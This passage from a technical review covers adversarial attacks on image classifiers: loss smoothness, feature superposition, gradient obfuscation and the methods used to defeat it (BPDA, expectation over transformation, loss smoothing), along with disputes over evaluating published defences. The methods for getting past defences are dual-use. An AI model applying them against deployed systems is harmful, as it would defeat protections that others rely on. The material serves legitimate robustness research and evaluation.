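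Qin and colleagues give a bound that separates the two contributions. For any allowed δ,

|L(x + δ) − L(x)| ≤ |δᵀg| + γ

A loss can be perfectly linear, with γ equal to zero, and still be steep enough for an attack to succeed easily. Cross-entropy limits how steep a nearly linear loss can be, because the softmax bends the loss when the scores change a lot. Qin and colleagues use a quadratic approximation to show that |δᵀg| is at most √(2γ/p), where p is the probability of the correct label. With p = 0.9 and γ = 0.1, the loss can rise by at most 0.47 + 0.1 = 0.57, from 0.11 to 0.68. This is just below 0.69, the loss at p = 0.5, so the label stays correct if the approximation is accurate. A small absolute error γ therefore implies robustness for a confident, correct classifier, but a small relative curvature C does not.

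The LLR regulariser penalises γ during training and, in most experiments, |δᵀg| as well. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy at 8/255 for Wide-ResNet-28-8 networks with softplus units. The strong attack targets each wrong class in turn.

| Training method | 20-step sign attack | Strong attack | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 56.8% | 48.8% | 8.0 points |
| TRADES | 51.6% | 49.5% | 2.2 points |
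| CURE | 48.6% | 45.4% | 3.1 points |
| LLR | 54.2% | 51.1% | 3.1 points |

Adversarial training has higher robust accuracy than LLR under the weaker attack but lower under the stronger one. Qin and colleagues suggest that adversarial training's larger drop may reflect some gradient obfuscation. But the stronger attack also uses a different objective, and Croce and Hein found that changing the objective can matter a good deal even on well-behaved networks. The benefit of LLR also depends on the perturbation budget. On ImageNet, LLR had 47.0% robust accuracy at 4/255, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training, but both were near 6% at 16/255.

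#### Flatness near an image and farther away

Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, study flatness in the weights of a network's last layer, not in the pixels. For one image, their measure of sharpness is

κ = ‖w‖² · Σⱼ ŷⱼ(1 − ŷⱼ) · ‖φ‖²

where w is the last layer's weights, ŷⱼ is the predicted probability of class j and φ is the list of features that enter the layer. They prove that low sharpness limits how much the loss can change when the features change slightly. If the features don't change too quickly with the pixels, the limit also holds for small changes to the image. The guarantee is local, and an attack whose budget reaches beyond that neighbourhood may still succeed.

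The middle factor of κ depends only on confidence. With two classes, it is 0.02 when the correct label has a probability of 0.99, rises to 0.5 at even odds and returns to 0.02 at a probability of 0.01. An attack that turns a confident correct answer into a confident wrong one therefore passes through a region where this factor is 25 times larger than at either end. Walter and colleagues observed that gradient-based attacks tend to move images from sharper regions into flat regions they call the "uncanny valley", where the network is confidently wrong.

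Measuring curvature only at the clean image or only at the adversarial one can miss the sharpest part of the path between them. The loss on the correct label can still be rising at the adversarial image even if curvature there is low. If the log-odds are linear, that loss rises at an almost constant rate once the network is confidently wrong, so the problem is nearly linear for later PGD steps.

Walter and colleagues also argue that robustness beyond a small neighbourhood requires the loss to curve sharply away from the data. This is compatible with the case for penalising curvature if the two apply at different distances. A classifier has to change its answer somewhere between a photograph of a cat and one of a dog. A robust classifier can keep its loss low and nearly linear throughout the perturbation budget and change its answer farther out.

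## What else could make attacks agree?

Attack runs can agree for reasons other than a smooth loss. They may exploit the same features (patterns a network uses to tell classes apart), or they may share design choices that produce similar perturbations on almost any network. These causes can also act together. For example, features can determine which directions raise the loss, while smoothness lets every optimiser find them. Shared features explain agreement between different networks better than smoothness does. For repeated runs on a single image classifier, the available experiments don't distinguish between the causes.

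### Shared features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that attacks change patterns that help to classify images but that people can't see. For two classes with labels y = ±1, they define a feature as any function f from images to numbers, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

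E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if some correlation survives the worst allowed perturbation of each image:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

Useful features that fail this second test are non-robust. Ordinary training rewards every useful feature, so networks learn non-robust ones too. An attack can change these features so that they count as evidence against the correct label.

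To test this, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each training image until a network assigned it to another class, then labelled it with that class. The training set looks mislabelled to a person, but new networks trained on it classified ordinary test images well. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real images of the new class.

Two networks trained on similar data probably learn similar non-robust features, which would explain why a perturbation computed on one network also fools another. The same reasoning applies to different algorithms on one network, and Menn and colleagues use it to explain why averaged perturbations from different algorithms resemble each other. They also split these perturbations into the part on the photographed object and the part on the background. The object part alone cut the average accuracy of four networks from 81.8% to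 between 32.2% and 37.0%, depending on the algorithm. The background part left it between 60.6% and 69.0%, although it covered more of the image.

However, a successful attack doesn't have to use shared features. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, attacked a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a modified version of PGD. Each step pushed the ResNet towards a chosen wrong class while pushing ten other networks towards the correct class. With a budget of 8/255, ordinary PGD reached the chosen class 99.6% of the time, and its perturbations transferred to a newly trained network 52.1% of the time. The modified attack reached the chosen class 98.6% of the time, but its perturbations transferred only 0.8% of the time.

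Both attacks targeted the same network, so perturbations with and without shared features must exist within the budget. PGD finds many that contain shared features, presumably because those features contribute to the gradient it follows. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial perturbations come from useful features. They also noted that new networks trained on the perturbations that failed to transfer learned almost nothing about real images. When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment, accuracy on ordinary test images was 23.7% with PGD's perturbations and 2.5% with the modified ones.

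Under the feature explanation, we should expect perturbations from different restarts to overlap somewhat, but not necessarily to have a cosine near 1, because a network uses many features and two runs may push on different ones. Agreement should also depend on the classes involved. Menn and colleagues found that networks changed a hen into a cock in similar ways, for example by enlarging its crest. For very different classes, such as a car and a snake, the perturbations from different networks tended to cancel when averaged.

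### Features in superposition

A layer of a network is in superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions then can't all be perpendicular, so changing one feature also changes the network's reading of others. This is called interference.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, the conference version of their 2025 paper, derive the best perturbation for a simple network of this kind. The input x has one block of numbers for each of k classes, and the correct class is the one whose block has the largest sum. The network compresses x into m numbers, with m smaller than k, and computes the class scores z from them:

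h = Wₑx, z = W_d h

Let w_c be the row of W_d that produces the score for class c. To change the label from class j to class t, an attack must raise the margin

z_t − z_j = (w_t − w_j)ᵀWₑx

This is linear in x, so the best perturbation under an ℓ2 budget follows its gradient:

δ ∝ Wₑᵀ(w_t − w_j)

Each input entry therefore changes in proportion to the overlap between its own direction in the hidden layer and w_t − w_j.

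For example, suppose that three classes have one input each and that the hidden layer has two dimensions. The classes' directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1)/√2. To change class 1 into class 2, the best perturbation lowers the first input by one unit, raises the second by one unit and lowers the third by √2 units. The third input changes the most, although it carries evidence for neither class. If the third direction were (1, 1)/√2 instead, the attack would not change the third input.

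As mentioned earlier, PGD's perturbations had cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97 with the formula's. Cross-entropy pushes towards several wrong classes at once, which may be why the match isn't exact. When the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network kept the class directions perpendicular, and in 1,000 attempts the attack never changed the predicted class without also changing which block had the largest sum.

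The arrangement of the directions depends on the training data. When the inputs were independent, networks trained from different random seeds arranged their classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred between them. Transfer rose to 33% when the inputs of paired classes tended to be active together. When a cyclic pattern linked the activity of all the classes, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement and 98% of attacks transferred. Rotating the whole arrangement by a matrix Q makes no difference, because the rotation cancels:

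(QWₑ)ᵀQ(w_t − w_j) = Wₑᵀ(w_t − w_j)

The high cosines between PGD and the formula fit the smoothness explanation just as well. The margin between two classes is exactly linear, so its curvature ratio r is 0, and all runs that follow it under an ℓ2 budget end at the same perturbation. Features set the direction here, and smoothness lets any gradient-based optimiser find it. The transfer results are more informative because transfer ranged from 5% to 98% even though all of these networks were equally linear. Smoothness alone therefore can't make attacks on different networks agree.

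Stevinson and colleagues also tested a version with ReLU units and again found cosines of 0.92 and 0.96. But the ReLUs act only on the final class scores, so the margin is still linear wherever both scores are positive. The result is therefore weak evidence of what would happen on a strongly curved loss.

#### Tests on image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues ran a more realistic test on vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them together. They trained these models with an m-dimensional layer just before the class scores. If interference drives an attack from class s to class t, the score of any other class c should change in proportion to w_cᵀ(w_t − w_s). They compared this prediction with the first-order effect of the actual perturbation on each score. They left out s and t because those scores would match automatically.

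On CIFAR-10, the average correlation was 0.89 with two dimensions and 0.16 with ten. In one case, an attack that changed the prediction from truck to car also lowered the score for horse and raised the score for ship, as expected from the class directions. In a network without a narrow layer, stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights) reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation similarly rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

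The figure of 0.89 is less impressive than it looks. The average overlap between class directions in the two-dimensional layer was 0.61, the same as for ten evenly spaced directions in a plane. With that arrangement, a random movement in the plane that merely favours class t over class s would produce an average correlation of about 0.6.

Interference in this layer also hardly affected how often attacks succeeded. Accuracy under PGD at 2/255 was 11.5% with two dimensions and 13.8% with ten. The arrangement of the class directions therefore helps explain which other classes an attack affects, but much of the networks' vulnerability must come from elsewhere, perhaps from earlier layers. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

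Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, make the stronger claim that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and reconstruct them. Making the features rarer increased superposition and made the networks more vulnerable, apart from a dip where features formed opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition.

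Gorton and Lewis could not measure superposition directly in a ResNet-18, so they used sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a layer's activity from a small number of learned features. The autoencoders worked better on adversarially trained networks, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition. But adversarial training also makes the loss smoother, so this comparison can't separate the effect of superposition from that of smoothness.

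Another of their measurements shows that attacks on the same features can still have very different effects inside the network. In the network's last stage, clean images activated 126 autoencoder features on average, FGSM images activated 128, and PGD images activated 351.

### Agreement built into the attack

Repeated runs of a deterministic attack such as BIM are identical when they start at the clean image, and different algorithms that start there with the same loss share their first gradient. If two attacks each took ten sign steps of equal size, and the first steps were identical but the other nine were unrelated, the cosine between their perturbations before clipping would be about 0.1. That is close to the lowest cosine between algorithms that Menn and colleagues found on a single network, though not all of their attacks use sign steps.

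Sign steps can push pixels to the same edge of the budget from different starts, but they don't create agreement between unrelated gradients. If the entries of two gradients follow a bell curve and the gradients have cosine c, their signs have a cosine of

(2/π) arcsin c

This is 0 when c is 0 and only 1/3 when c is 1/2, so a high cosine between sign-based perturbations still requires gradients that largely agree.

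Attacks leave recognisable marks on their perturbations. Nicholson (2023), in *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples*, trained a ResNet-50 to identify an attack from its perturbation alone. The data covered five attacks, four of them at four budgets each, and the network identified the correct combination of attack and budget 99.4% of the time. These marks may be in the size or texture of the changes, so they needn't raise the cosine between two perturbations. But they are a reason not to attribute every similarity between perturbations to the classifier under attack.

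#### One loss, one wrong class

The choice of loss can also lead runs to the same wrong class. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, illustrate this with a linear classifier that has three classes and a single input. The attack maximises the margin loss, which is the highest wrong score minus the correct score. To the right of the clean input, the score of one wrong class gets closer to the correct score but never exceeds it within the budget. To the left, the score of the other wrong class does exceed it.

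Each run climbs towards whichever wrong class leads at its starting point. In the first version of the example, half of single runs succeed, so an attack with two random starts succeeds 75% of the time. In a harder version, the same attack succeeds only 25% of the time, so about 87% of single runs end at the same failing perturbation. The class scores are linear in both versions, but the margin loss has two maxima because it switches from one wrong class to the other.

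The MultiTargeted attack assigns a different wrong class to each restart and maximises that class's score minus the correct class's score. On a linear network, it always finds the best perturbation if every wrong class gets a restart. On adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, extra restarts of ordinary PGD soon stopped helping, and one MultiTargeted restart per wrong class did better than hundreds of ordinary PGD restarts. The difference was small, though, with robust accuracy on Mądry's network at 44.51% under ordinary PGD and 44.05% under MultiTargeted for the same number of gradient computations.

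On Mądry's MNIST network, ordinary PGD was slightly better, at 88.21% against 88.43%. Gowal and colleagues found that this network behaved much less linearly near test images than the CIFAR-10 networks, so varying the starting point mattered more than varying the target class. That fits the smoothness explanation, but the two datasets differ in many other ways.

*Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) provides further evidence that using a single loss can limit an attack's search. Its attacks start from the clean image and switch between two or three losses during a 100-step run. Every combination that included the cross-entropy produced lower robust accuracy than any of its losses used alone.

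The wrong class each run reaches also limits how high the cosine between runs can be. If all class directions are equally long and equally spaced, the differences w_a − w_j and w_b − w_j have a cosine of 0.5. So if the earlier layers preserve angles, two runs on a linear network can each find the best perturbation for their own wrong class and still have a cosine of only 0.5. If the loss leads both runs to the same class, the cosine can be 1. Studies that compare directions should therefore report which class each run reached.

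### An experiment to separate the causes

A good experiment would run many random restarts on each image and record the final losses, the wrong classes predicted and the cosines between the perturbations. It would then change curvature, features and attack design one at a time.

The linear network of Stevinson and colleagues is a convenient place to vary curvature, because we can add a fine ripple to its margin without touching the weights:

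A cos(ω uᵀδ)

Here u is a unit vector perpendicular to the margin's gradient, which has length G. If A is 1% of Gε, the ripple never changes the margin by more than 1% of the rise that an attack can achieve. The curvature ratio becomes

r = Aω²ε/G = 0.01(ωε)²

The value of r is 0.01 when ωε = 1 and 100 when ωε = 100. One ripple would affect only one direction, so the experiment would need ripples along many perpendicular directions. Splitting the height A equally among n ripples divides r by n, but a higher frequency can offset this. The experiment would also need to try several step sizes, because long steps could jump over the ripples.

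If agreement depends on smoothness, the cosines between restarts should fall as ω rises. If shared features are enough, the cosines should stay high.

One way to round off the kinks in a trained image classifier without changing its weights is to replace each ReLU with a softplus unit, log(1 + eˢᵘ)/s, and vary the sharpness s. The test would be fair only for values of s that barely change the class scores on clean images, since a larger change could mean the features had changed too.

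Researchers could instead vary the features by using another kind of dataset from Ilyas and colleagues, who rebuilt each training image to keep mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on these images produced a fairly robust classifier, which suggests that it relied on different features from a classifier trained on the original images. Researchers could compare such classifiers with ordinary ones that have similar curvature ratios and gradient alignment. Adversarial training is a poor substitute because it changes both features and curvature.

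Finally, the experimenter would keep the network fixed and vary the starting point, the step type and the target class. If agreement disappears when every run has a random start and its own target class, the attack's design probably caused much of it.

#### Existing work that comes close

The linear networks already cover the case where features vary but curvature does not. Stevinson and colleagues also varied the attack on these networks. With 90 classes and 30 hidden dimensions, the average cosine similarity between the perturbations and the direction predicted by the formula was 0.97 for PGD, 0.79 for SPSA, which estimates gradients from changes in the loss, and 0.55 for Square Attack. The features and the linear margin were the same for all three, so the choice of algorithm alone can greatly change the direction of the perturbation.

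Other work varies smoothness but measures how attacks transfer between networks. *TRS* (2021) proves that few perturbations transfer between two networks if both have smooth losses and their gradients are perpendicular. Perpendicular gradients don't guarantee this without smoothness, because the networks' class boundaries can run close together while staying perpendicular almost everywhere. So smoothness preserves whatever relation the gradients have, including disagreement.

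Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, found that adversarial training makes a network smoother but its gradients less similar to those of other networks. As the training budget grew, the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian fell quickly and then levelled off, while gradient similarity fell steadily. Transfer rose at first, then fell as the budget grew further.

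Label smoothing, which trains a network to be slightly less confident, also lowered the eigenvalue and made gradients less similar, but transfer from a CIFAR-10 network to a VGG-16 at 8/255 fell from 71.4% to 44.8%. Here the loss of similarity seems to have outweighed any gain in smoothness. Some of that gain may not be real, though, because Zhang and colleagues don't divide the eigenvalue by the gradient's length, and label smoothing may have shrunk both.

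None of these experiments varies curvature while keeping the features fixed and then compares restarts on the same network. The ripple test would need only a small linear network and an ordinary PGD attack.

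## What happens when a defence makes the loss rough?

A rough loss can make gradients useless to an attacker without removing any of the adversarial perturbations within the budget. Researchers call this gradient obfuscation or gradient masking. The defence then has high robust accuracy under a standard attack, but this accuracy falls, often by tens of points, once an attacker recovers the overall slope of the loss. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), a benchmark built from published defences, names gradient masking as the most common reason for incorrect claims of robustness.

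### Three ways to spoil a gradient

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, distinguish three kinds of obfuscation.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong. A defence may cause them by being numerically unstable or by using an operation with no useful derivative, such as rounding pixel values. Athalye and colleagues also include differentiable operations whose gradients don't lead to a higher loss overall.

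Stochastic gradients come from defences that randomise the network or the image transformation at test time. Each pass gives a different gradient, and a single one may be a poor estimate of the average.

Very deep computations can make gradients vanish or explode, as when a defence cleans an image by running a network many times in a loop. If each of 100 passes multiplies the gradient by 0.3, the result is around 10⁻⁵², which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. Even an attack that uses only the gradient's sign then has no direction to step in.

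Athalye and colleagues developed a way round each kind of problem. Many defences with shattered gradients first pass the image through a function g that barely changes it, so g(x) ≈ x. The attacker can apply g when computing the loss but treat its derivative as 1 when computing the gradient. This is the simplest form of backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). For defences with long loops, the attacker describes the image with different variables so that the gradient doesn't have to pass through the loop. For random defences, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.

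Athalye and colleagues tried these methods on nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, leaving out those with mathematical guarantees. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Four fell to 0% accuracy, one to 5% and one to 9%. The seventh kept 55% accuracy on MNIST, but they argue that its principle gives no protection and that their attack failed only because of imperfections in the actual defence.

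Researchers then began to test their own defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still circumvented thirteen published defences whose authors had tried to test them this way.

### Why averaging brings back the slope

The one-pixel loss 10δ + 0.02 cos(1000δ), the steep slope with a fine ripple from the start of the report, shows what goes wrong. Its gradient is

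10 − 20 sin(1000δ)

This is negative at a third of all points, so small steps stall even though the highest losses are near the right-hand end of the range.

One remedy is to climb a smoothed version of the loss. In *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape*, Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues average the loss over Gaussian noise added to the image:

L̃(x) = E[L(x + η)], with η ~ N(0, σ²I)

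This averaging leaves a straight slope unchanged and multiplies the amplitude of a ripple of frequency ω by exp(−ω²σ²/2). For the example above with σ = 0.003, that factor is 0.011, so the smoothed gradient stays between 9.8 and 10.2.

Nobody can compute this average exactly over thousands of pixel values, so the attack samples m noisy copies of the current image and averages their gradients:

∇L̃(x) ≈ (1/m) Σ ∇L(x + ηᵢ)

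On the ripple, a single gradient has the correct sign two thirds of the time, while the average of 16 gradients does more than 99% of the time.

Smoothing also gives the loss a smoothness constant β, which ReLU networks generally lack. If the loss never changes by more than K per unit of distance, the smoothed loss has a β of at most about 0.8K/σ. The ℓ2 threshold for agreement between runs can then apply, but only to the smoothed loss. A larger σ lowers β but may also move the maxima away from those of the loss the attacker wants to maximize.

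Averaging gradients has a blind spot, because it misses sudden jumps in the loss. Suppose the loss is a staircase that goes up by 0.1 whenever δ increases by 0.1. The smoothed staircase rises with an average slope of 1, but the gradient is zero on every step, so any number of sampled gradients average to zero. An attacker can recover the slope from loss values instead:

∇L̃(x) = E[L(x + η) η] / σ²

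This formula needs no gradients, but it usually takes far more samples when there are thousands of pixels.

For a random defence, the attacker averages over the defence's own randomness. This method, expectation over transformation (EoT), relies on the fact that the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

∇E[L(t(x))] = E[∇L(t(x))]

Here t is the random transformation that the defence applies. Suppose one pixel's true slope is a tenth of the typical noise in its gradient. If the noise follows a bell curve, a single draw has the correct sign 54% of the time, the average of 20 draws 67%, and the average of 256 draws 95%. Twenty draws per step is a common choice, so an evaluation can use EoT and still follow a mostly noisy direction.

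EoT gives a more precise estimate of the slope at one image, but no information about the slope a short distance away. If the average loss is rough, the attacker also needs smoothing. The two methods are equivalent when the defence's only randomness is Gaussian noise on the pixels, because EoT then computes the gradient of a loss already smoothed by that noise.

### Six defences before and after smoothing

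Eustratiadis and colleagues tested smoothing on six defences. Four of them (PNI, L2P, SE-SNN and WCA) add random noise inside the network and differ in how they shape it. The other two are deterministic. k-WTA replaces ReLU with a discontinuous function that keeps only a layer's largest activations, and Anti-Adversaries (AA) adds a layer in front of the network that makes the loss discontinuous.

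The table gives the robust accuracy of ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The smoothed attacks averaged over 16 noisy copies of the image at every step. For random defences, they also averaged over 16 draws of the defence's randomness for each copy.

| Defence | PGD, 10 steps | Smoothed, 10 steps | PGD, 100 steps | Smoothed, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNI | 49.4% | 34.8% | 31.4% | 13.7% |
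| L2P | 56.1% | 47.2% | 20.5% | 18.2% |
| SE-SNN | 39.8% | 21.3% | 13.9% | 12.5% |
| WCA | 61.7% | 53.3% | 58.6% | 37.6% |
| AA | 63.2% | 43.9% | 43.6% | 25.9% |
| k-WTA | 58.0% | 33.1% | 48.2% | 30.7% |

Smoothing helped in every case, but it did not always beat taking more ordinary steps. For k-WTA, ten smoothed steps used 160 gradients and left 33.1% accuracy, while 100 ordinary steps left 48.2%, so smoothing gave a clear gain for roughly similar computation. For AA, the two attacks tied. For L2P, 100 ordinary steps lowered accuracy far more than ten smoothed ones. Extra steps can partly replace averaging because the errors in successive noisy steps tend to cancel.

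The result for k-WTA is a little surprising, since averaged gradients leave out the jumps that make its loss discontinuous. The slopes between the jumps must still have contained enough information to guide the attack.

Eustratiadis and colleagues tested each kind of averaging alone against the random defences. For PNI, ten-step PGD without either left 50.6% accuracy. EoT alone left 49.1%, smoothing alone left 48.7%, and both together left 34.8%. They conclude that the two methods serve different purposes. That is plausible, but the combined attack used 256 gradients per step, while each method alone used 16, or at most 32 in a further test.

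The attack worked best with a width σ near 0.05 and got weaker on either side, because very close samples don't smooth the loss and very distant ones give little information about the image under attack. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this σ is larger than the budget of 0.031, so the attack averaged over images that it was not allowed to return.

### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

A dispute over one defence shows how hard it can be to tell a robust classifier from one whose loss is only rough. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) proposed a classifier that resisted standard attacks without adversarial training.

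The defence has two parts. The first is inspired by the small, constant movements of the human eye. It makes copies of a CIFAR image at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels, scales them back to full size and stacks them into one input with 12 channels. Each copy gets random noise, a shift of up to three pixels, and small changes in contrast and colour.

The second part combines predictions from many layers of the same network. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had found that an attack which makes the final layer mistake a dog for a car often leaves the middle layers still favouring "dog". Averaging the layers' scores would let one very confident wrong layer decide the result, so they designed a different rule, CrossMax. It works in three steps:

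1. From each predictor's scores, subtract that predictor's highest score.
2. From each class's scores, subtract the highest score that any predictor gives the class.
3. For each class, take the median of the remaining scores, or the k-th highest.

With a fine-tuned ResNet-152, Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255. The CIFAR-100 result was five points above the best existing defence. Adding light adversarial training raised these to about 78% and 51%. Attacks on the model also produced changes that people could recognise as features of the target class. They took this as support for their "Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis", which holds that a model is robust if attacks on it typically look meaningful to people.

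CrossMax also makes gradients less useful, partly by design. Its score for a class depends on whichever predictor is at the median. When an attack pushes that predictor's score up, another predictor becomes the median and the gradient switches to that one. If the predictors' gradients are perpendicular, every switch turns the direction of steepest ascent by 90°. An attack on the plain average of the predictors pushes all of them at once, without these switches.

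In *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024) plotted the loss around test images and found it full of spikes. They traced the spikes to the randomness and the ensembling rule, and the plots became smoother as they dealt with both. Standard adaptive techniques then reduced robust accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100.

#### The bug and the correction

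Those are the corrected figures. The first version of the evaluation, from November 2024, reported robust accuracy close to zero, partly because of a programming error. Fort (2025) describes the error in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. The attack ran in rounds and kept the change in each round within 8/255, but it measured that change from the previous round's output instead of from the clean image, so the changes added up. When Fort repeated the attack, the largest change was 15.8/255 after two rounds, 23.6/255 after three and about 30.5/255 after four. The default of 20 rounds allowed up to 160/255, enough to obscure most of the original image.

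Fort found the error in December 2024 while trying to reproduce the attack. The evaluators acknowledged it at once and published a corrected version in February 2025.

The correction changed the size of the effect much more than the conclusion. Robust accuracy still fell by 51 points on CIFAR-10 and 34 on CIFAR-100 when the attack stayed within the budget. The evaluators still credit the defence with some robustness. Accuracy of 11% or 14% is low, but ordinary networks usually fall to near 0% at this budget, and this defence used no adversarial training. They also say the recognisable perturbations may be the more convincing part of the original case.

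Fort objects that the evaluation used a demonstration version of the model. With a stronger version, based on all 54 layers of a ResNet-152, Fort measured a preliminary robust accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100. If the true figure isn't far above 20%, it is less than half the 48% estimated with AutoAttack, and the two sides disagree less than they seem to.

Fort also questions what should count as a successful attack. At a lecture, Fort showed two attacked images. The attacks had changed the model's answer from house to road for one and from sea to mountain for the other. When given a short list of classes, the audience mostly chose the model's new answers. If a perturbation changes what people see, it seems wrong to count the model's new answer as an error. But two chosen images are very weak evidence, and a fair test would need many images, unattacked controls and viewers who haven't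 heard the hypothesis.

The case does weaken the Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis. This model's perturbations looked meaningful, and most of its apparent robustness disappeared anyway.

Bugs can also make a defence look more robust than it is. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, found an error in the evaluation code of a defence accepted at a leading security conference. Changing one line reduced the model's accuracy to 0%. Yu, Gao and Xu (2022), in *MORA*, also found that evaluations using leading attacks greatly overestimated the robustness of ensemble defences.

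### Fully differentiable networks can obfuscate too

Rounding, randomness and long loops are visible in a defence's code, so an evaluator knows to look for them. But in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) produced severe gradient obfuscation without any of these.

They placed a small denoising network, the front end, before an ordinary classifier. The front end is fully differentiable and has a skip connection, which adds the input directly to the output and normally helps gradients to pass. They froze the classifier and trained only the front end on adversarial images, for at most one epoch, with a learning rate of about 0.000001. The method worked on all three datasets and with every type of classifier they tried.

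On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 with the front end had 91% accuracy on clean images and 88% under 50-step PGD with five restarts. Its accuracy was 0% when the attack treated the front end's derivative as 1.

A front end can have this effect while hardly changing the image. Consider the one-pixel function

f(x) = x + 0.001 sin(5000x)

The output never differs from the input by more than 0.001, but the derivative is 1 + 5 cos(5000x), which ranges from −4 to 6 and has the wrong sign at 44% of points. This is only an illustration. Boytsov and colleagues don't establish that the same mechanism operates in their networks, but one of their results fits it. A version of PGD that estimates slopes from changes in the loss over a finite distance reduced accuracy to 5% with the front end and 3% without it. The loss must still have had a slope the attack could follow over that distance, so it was probably rough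 at a fine scale rather than flat.

The largest gap appeared when the front end was combined with a classifier that had already undergone weak adversarial training, at a budget of 2/255. The table shows accuracy on 500 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. The random ensemble picks one of three such models at random for each pass. The adaptive attack computes perturbations without the front end, then applies them to the complete model.

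| Model | No attack | Gradient attacks | AutoAttack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 95.2% | 92.4% | 41.0% | 15.2% |
| Random ensemble | 94.4% | 92.4% | 90.8% | 18.2% |

For the single model, nearly all of AutoAttack's success came from the gradient-free Square Attack. Randomness blocked this attack, because it compares the model's scores before and after each trial change, and that comparison is unreliable when the scores come from different models. Even on a random ensemble of three ordinary ResNet-18s with no front end, Square Attack left 76% accuracy, while plain PGD reduced it to 2%. Since the front end blocked the gradient attacks, an evaluation that includes both types of attack can still overestimate the combined defence's accuracy under attack by more than 70 points.

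Boytsov and colleagues also tested whether AutoAttack can handle random ensembles. They combined three adversarially trained models with different architectures and no front ends. Accuracy was between 64% and 67% under plain PGD, and between 29% and 47% under AutoAttack, whose version for random defences uses EoT to average over the randomness. The AutoAttack range is slightly below the models' average accuracy when PGD attacks them one at a time. So averaging is enough to attack a random ensemble when the individual losses are reasonably smooth.

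### Rough, flat and misleading losses

A rough loss and a flat one can both defeat an attack, but they affect agreement between runs differently. On a rough loss, runs should disagree, because each one stalls on a different nearby peak. They differ most clearly in their perturbations and may not differ in their losses.

Suppose that each of the 3,072 entries of a CIFAR-10 image adds 10δ + 0.02 cos(1000δ) to the loss, where δ is the perturbation of that entry and lies between −1 and 1. The highest possible loss is about 30,700. Runs with tiny steps stall near their random starts, where positive and negative contributions largely cancel, so their final losses are close to 0, with a typical spread of about 320. The final losses would therefore form a cluster only about 1% as wide as the maximum loss, even though every run had missed almost all of the possible increase. The perturbations from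 different runs would be nearly perpendicular to each other.

Step size should matter on a rough loss, since a long step can jump over the ripples. Croce and Hein saw a large effect of this kind on the restricted hidden space defence.

On a flat or saturated loss, attack runs can agree perfectly on a poor result, as they did on the neural level sets network, whose gradient rounds to zero. Restarts from random points would return unrelated perturbations with nearly equal losses, and restarts from the clean image would return it unchanged. Averaging gradients doesn't help here because they are all zero.

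Networks that store their numbers at low precision raise a similar problem. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) points out that the derivative of a rounding operation is zero almost everywhere, so standard gradient attacks may have no gradient to follow. An attacker can compute the perturbation on a full-precision copy of the network, because the copy's smooth gradients point in roughly the right direction. Rounding makes the loss flat, but the low-precision network keeps nearly all of the original's weaknesses.

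A loss can also be smooth but slope in the wrong direction. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) studies attackers who see only a classifier's scores and must estimate the slope from them. The *Gradient Confusion* defence alters the scores so that the estimated direction is consistently biased. Averaging estimates reduces random error but not this bias. The defence withstood the stronger of two adaptive attacks better than two rival defences did, though the paper acknowledges that this doesn't prove the bias was the cause. Under such a defence, attack runs might agree in both loss and direction and still be wrong, so smoothness makes agreement more likely but doesn't improve the answer.

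### Recent defences

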